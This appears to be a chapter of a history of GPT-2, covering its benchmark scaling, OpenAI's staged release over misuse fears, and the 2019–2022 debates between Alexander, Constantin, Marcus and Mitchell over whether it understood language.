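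GPT-2 also set records on seven of eight text-prediction tests. To check whether it had memorised the answers, the researchers searched the training data for eight-word runs that also appeared in the tests. They found some overlap, but it made little difference. On LAMBADA, a test in which the program has to supply the last word of a passage, removing every overlapping example lowered accuracy only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

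### What size added

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes. The table gives each model's results on LAMBADA, whose passages are chosen so that people can guess the last word only after reading the earlier sentences.

| Weights | Accuracy | Perplexity | OpenAI released it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 46.0% | 35.1 | February 2019 |
| 345 million | 55.5% | 15.6 | May 2019 |
| 762 million | 60.1% | 10.9 | August 2019 |
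| 1,542 million | 63.2% | 8.6 | November 2019 |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model's predictions are. If the model assigns probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* correct words, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). GPT-2's perplexity of 8.6 means that its predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 8.6 equally likely words. The previous record was 99, and OpenAI estimated human perplexity at about 1 or 2.

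Radford and colleagues describe the improvement across tasks as log-linear, meaning that each doubling in model size adds about the same improvement. On LAMBADA, however, the gains shrank from about 6 points of accuracy per doubling to 4 and then 3. At 3 points per doubling, reaching the human score of 95% would take about ten more doublings, or a model with some 2 trillion weights. That sounded absurd in 2019 to anyone who didn't take OpenAI's figures on compute growth seriously. Another encouraging sign was that the largest model was still improving when the researchers stopped training it.

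### "Too dangerous to release"

OpenAI at first released only the smallest version of GPT-2 because it worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or produce spam and abuse in bulk. It called this decision an experiment and wrote that it was not sure it was right. Explaining the decision in *The Next Word* (Seabrook, 2019), Dario Amodei said that a piece of writing had until then been like a certificate that a human was involved, but no longer was.

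Headlines turned OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 into a story about an AI "too dangerous to release". *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?* (Mitchell, 2019) reports that researchers were divided. Some praised OpenAI's caution. Others called the announcement a publicity stunt and said GPT-2 was no more dangerous than language models that were already public. They also objected that OpenAI had published a scientific paper whose results nobody else could check.

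The critics were right that withholding the model would not keep it out of circulation for long. In August two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy, trained with free research credits on Google's cloud. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. But OpenAI had never said it could prevent copying. It had hoped to limit who could copy the model at first and to give people time to discuss the problem, and they got about six months. Its worry about cheap fake text was also reasonable, if early. Mitchell typed the false claim that vaccines cause autism into the 774-million-weight version (the third size in the table, by a slightly different count). After several tries, it produced a fluent passage supporting the claim, with links to two real papers, neither about vaccines or autism.

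None of this showed how intelligent GPT-2 was. A program can be dangerous without being intelligent if it writes plausible nonsense cheaply, so the label "too dangerous" probably made GPT-2 seem more capable than it was.

### Skills that nobody had taught

Scott Alexander thought GPT-2 was doing a weaker version of what brains do. In *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* (2019), he argued that modelling language requires modelling the world to some extent. Given one sentence about Legolas and Gimli attacking some orcs, GPT-2 wrote a battle scene in which Aragorn and Gandalf appeared, good defeated evil and everyone made speeches. But it muddled the details. Gimli was in the thick of the battle but hadn't taken part in it, and there seemed to be two Rings.

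Alexander thought GPT-2's writing read like a dream. He suggested a link to one theory of the brain, in which it constantly predicts what it will sense. Your senses correct these predictions when you are awake, but when you are asleep the predictions continue uncorrected, much as GPT-2's do after its opening line. He also suggested that this might just be how bad prediction machines sound. The second explanation looks better now, since later models also generate text without this kind of correction and can keep a story consistent.

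That same month he made the argument about general ability. *GPT-2 as step toward general intelligence*, a summary of his post, quotes him as saying that GPT-2 had "faculties", such as counting from one to five, working out acronyms and writing poetry. It had gained these without being taught them, by learning to predict words, and he expected that reasoning could come the same way. He imagined a predictor with nearly unlimited data and computing power, given the opening "P != NP", a famous unproved conjecture about which problems computers can solve quickly. The data would contain many proofs, and the simplest way to predict the next step of any proof would be to model mathematics. The predictor could then keep predicting steps until it had finished the proof.

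Alexander agreed with critics that GPT-2 was just a pattern-matcher, but he thought the same was true of Einstein. He compared pattern-matching to plagiarism. A careless plagiarist copies a sentence and a more careful one rearranges it, but nobody calls it plagiarism when the most careful take only the idea and put it in their own words.

The web pages GPT-2 was trained on were full of poems, lists and translated quotations, so it was "untaught" only in the sense that nobody had picked out these examples and marked the answers. The thought experiment has held up better than its assumptions probably justified, since it required resources that nobody could have. By 2026 language models were proving famous theorems on finite computers, though their developers had also trained them by rewarding correct answers, which goes beyond predicting text.

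Sarah Constantin, a writer who had studied mathematics at graduate school, was struck more by GPT-2's readers than by the model itself. In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, Constantin (2019) found that OpenAI's samples seemed normal when skimmed but absurd when read carefully. In one made-up news story, scientists named some unicorns "Ovid's Unicorn" after their distinctive horn, but the next sentence described them as having four horns. Some of Constantin's acquaintances could find no mistakes in the samples even when asked to look for them.

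Constantin concluded that OpenAI had passed the Turing test "against humans on autopilot", and that a lot of human speech isn't attentive either. The post quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who had found in eighteen years of grading essays that the median student mostly learns which words go together. Such students usually go wrong when familiar phrases suggest an incorrect answer. Constantin had also interviewed job applicants who all seemed bright, but the vast majority could not solve a simple maths problem.

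Constantin's comparison narrows the gap between GPT-2 and people mainly by taking a lower view of people. Constantin did not think that GPT-2 could reason, and wrote that effortful attention was generally beyond machine learning at the time. On this account, GPT-2 had matched the easy part of human language, and its success was weak evidence of when machines would match the rest.

### Marcus's trophies and cookies

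Gary Marcus had listed the weaknesses of deep learning in 2018, and he later tested GPT-2 for them. His essay *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020, began by praising the model as remarkably fluent, usually on topic and good at handling typing errors. If a prompt said that the writer grew up in Athens and broke off after "fluent", GPT-2 continued with "Greek", although no engineer had given it a list of countries and languages.

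Marcus then tested GPT-2 on arithmetic. Given a prompt that put two trophies on a table, added another and ended with "the total number is", GPT-2 continued, "five trophies and I'm like, 'Well, I can live with that, right?'" For one cookie on each of four plates, it gave a total of 24, with "5 as a topping and 2 as the filling". It also made mistakes about the languages spoken in less famous places, writing that someone who grew up in Mykonos spoke fluent Creole and that someone from Hamburg spoke fluent English. On a set of test questions that Marcus had presented in December, it got about 20.6% right.

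Alexander had credited GPT-2 with counting from one to five. He and Marcus could both be right, because reciting numbers in order is a common pattern in text, while adding up trophies requires keeping track of what is on the table. Marcus thought the second ability was the one that mattered. Ilya Sutskever had told The New Yorker that predicting the next word perfectly would be equivalent to understanding. Marcus replied that people can understand words perfectly well without having predicted them, as when Shakespeare compares somebody to a summer's day. He saw GPT-2 as an enormous test of the philosopher John Locke's view that minds learn nearly everything from experience, and concluded that "so far it has failed".

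The Shakespeare example shows that understanding doesn't require perfect prediction. It doesn't refute Sutskever's claim, which was that perfect prediction would require understanding. To predict the last line of a detective story, for instance, you would have to work out who did it. Marcus's claim that GPT-2 was nowhere near predicting that well was better supported.

### Mitchell's missing world model

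Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, reached a similar verdict two months before Marcus. OpenAI had admitted to occasional "world modeling failures", such as fires burning under water, but Mitchell thought this was far too mild because GPT-2 had "no world models whatsoever". Her own copy produced the claim that boiling water turns it into iced water. If you hear that Susan got a flu shot, you know without being told that it hurt a little, that a nurse or doctor probably gave it and that Susan doesn't live at the doctor's office. Mitchell thought even the best AI of the day lacked this sort of knowledge.

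Mitchell's best evidence concerned pronouns. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", *they* means the lions, but changing "predators" to "meaty" makes it mean the zebras. GPT-2 answered such questions by calculating the probability of the sentence with "because the lions are predators" and with "because the zebras are predators", then choosing the more probable version. It scored a record 70.7% this way. But Mitchell reports that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI found clues to the answers in some of the questions. "Lions" and "predators" often appear close together in text, so a program can choose the lions without understanding the sentence. On a new set of questions that avoided such clues, GPT-2 scored 51%, about the same as guessing.

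That is stronger evidence than either side's selected examples, since it explains how GPT-2 could get the right answers for the wrong reason. However, it applies only to GPT-2. GPT-4, a much larger successor, scored 87.5% on the new set in 2023, not far below the human score of 94%.

### Asking a text predictor to do sums

Alexander (2022) answered Marcus in June 2022 with *My Bet*, in which he gave a recent version of GPT-3 nine of the questions that GPT-2 had failed. It answered that there were three trophies on the table and four cookies on the plates. It got between five and seven questions right, depending on how strictly you grade the answers.

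Alexander also argued that some of the questions were unfair to a program that imitates text. GPT-3 still answered that somebody who grew up in Trenton, New Jersey, would speak fluent Spanish. The logical answer is English, but Americans hardly ever tell each other, in English, that they speak fluent English, so in real writing the next word may well be "Spanish". Nothing in the prompt indicated that it was a test. When Alexander asked instead for the person's most likely first language, GPT-3 answered English.

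OpenAI's own results support him. GPT-2 at first scored only 52.7% on LAMBADA. Most of its wrong answers were sensible ways to continue the sentence but couldn't be its last word, and nothing in the input indicated that the answer had to be the last word. When the researchers filtered out very common words, which rarely end a sentence, the score rose to 63.2%.

A single answer from GPT-2 is also hard to interpret because the model picks each word at random, weighted by probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after Marcus's opening it gave "three" a probability of 30% and every other word less. "Three" would be the most likely answer, but GPT-2 would still write something else 70% of the time. Marcus saw the answers change from one attempt to the next.

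These replies are a better defense of the answer "Spanish" in the Trenton example than of the answer "five" in the trophy example. Few people write that two and one make five, whatever their purpose, and a model that had tracked the number of trophies would have given "three" nearly all the probability.

Marcus replied within days in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* He accepted that some of his examples no longer worked but thought the models still had no picture of the world. He also passed on an objection from his collaborator, the computer scientist Ernest Davis, that Alexander had retested only the questions the older models got wrong. When answers are partly random, this makes any model seem to improve. If GPT-2 itself had retried the nine questions and got 20.6% right, as it did on Marcus's test, it would have "fixed" about two. Five to seven is still clearly better, but when Davis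 reran a larger set of questions that he and Marcus had written for GPT-3, the improvement was more modest and some answers had got worse.

Marcus then offered to bet that he and Davis could find plenty of failures in GPT-4 within a day. They probably would have won, as GPT-4 made many mistakes. It had little trouble with the old questions, though, and *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that it answered 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed. By 2026, counting trophies and cookies was trivial for language models. They had learned to do it without the built-in knowledge that Marcus, based on GPT-2's failures, thought they would need, but with a good deal of training beyond predicting the next word.

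### The mood before GPT-3

GPT-2 was famous by the end of 2019. In December, The Economist printed an interview with it, choosing the most coherent or funniest of five answers to each question. AI Dungeon 2, a text adventure game built on GPT-2, was earning $16,000 a month from supporters. Sutskever told Seabrook that with enough data and computing power GPT-2 would "do amazing things", and compared the work to alchemy. In a debate with Marcus that December, Yoshua Bengio said that Transformers worked incredibly well.

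This enthusiasm had very little effect on the forecasts. In the late 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, the median date for human-level AI had hardly changed since 2016, although respondents now expected an AI to write a best-seller much sooner. They seem to have concluded that machines would soon write well, and that this had little to do with general intelligence. One reader of Constantin's post thought AGI might be about 75 years away if bigger statistical models were enough, but doubted that they were.

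The sceptics were, if anything, more confident. Mitchell wrote in November that open-ended conversation was still far beyond AI. She said she would bet against more layers and better data being enough to produce something like the talking computer in Star Trek without any real understanding. ChatGPT came close to that computer three years later, so either she would have lost the bet or the models had acquired some understanding. Rodney Brooks was just as dismissive of machine learning in his review of 1 January 2020, and Marcus wrote later that month that it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

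GPT-3, released in mid-2020, had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but over a hundred times as many weights (175 billion). It could often do a new task when given a few examples in its prompt, which persuaded many more people that larger language models might lead to general AI. Marcus and Davis tested it that August and called it "a fluent spouter of bullshit".
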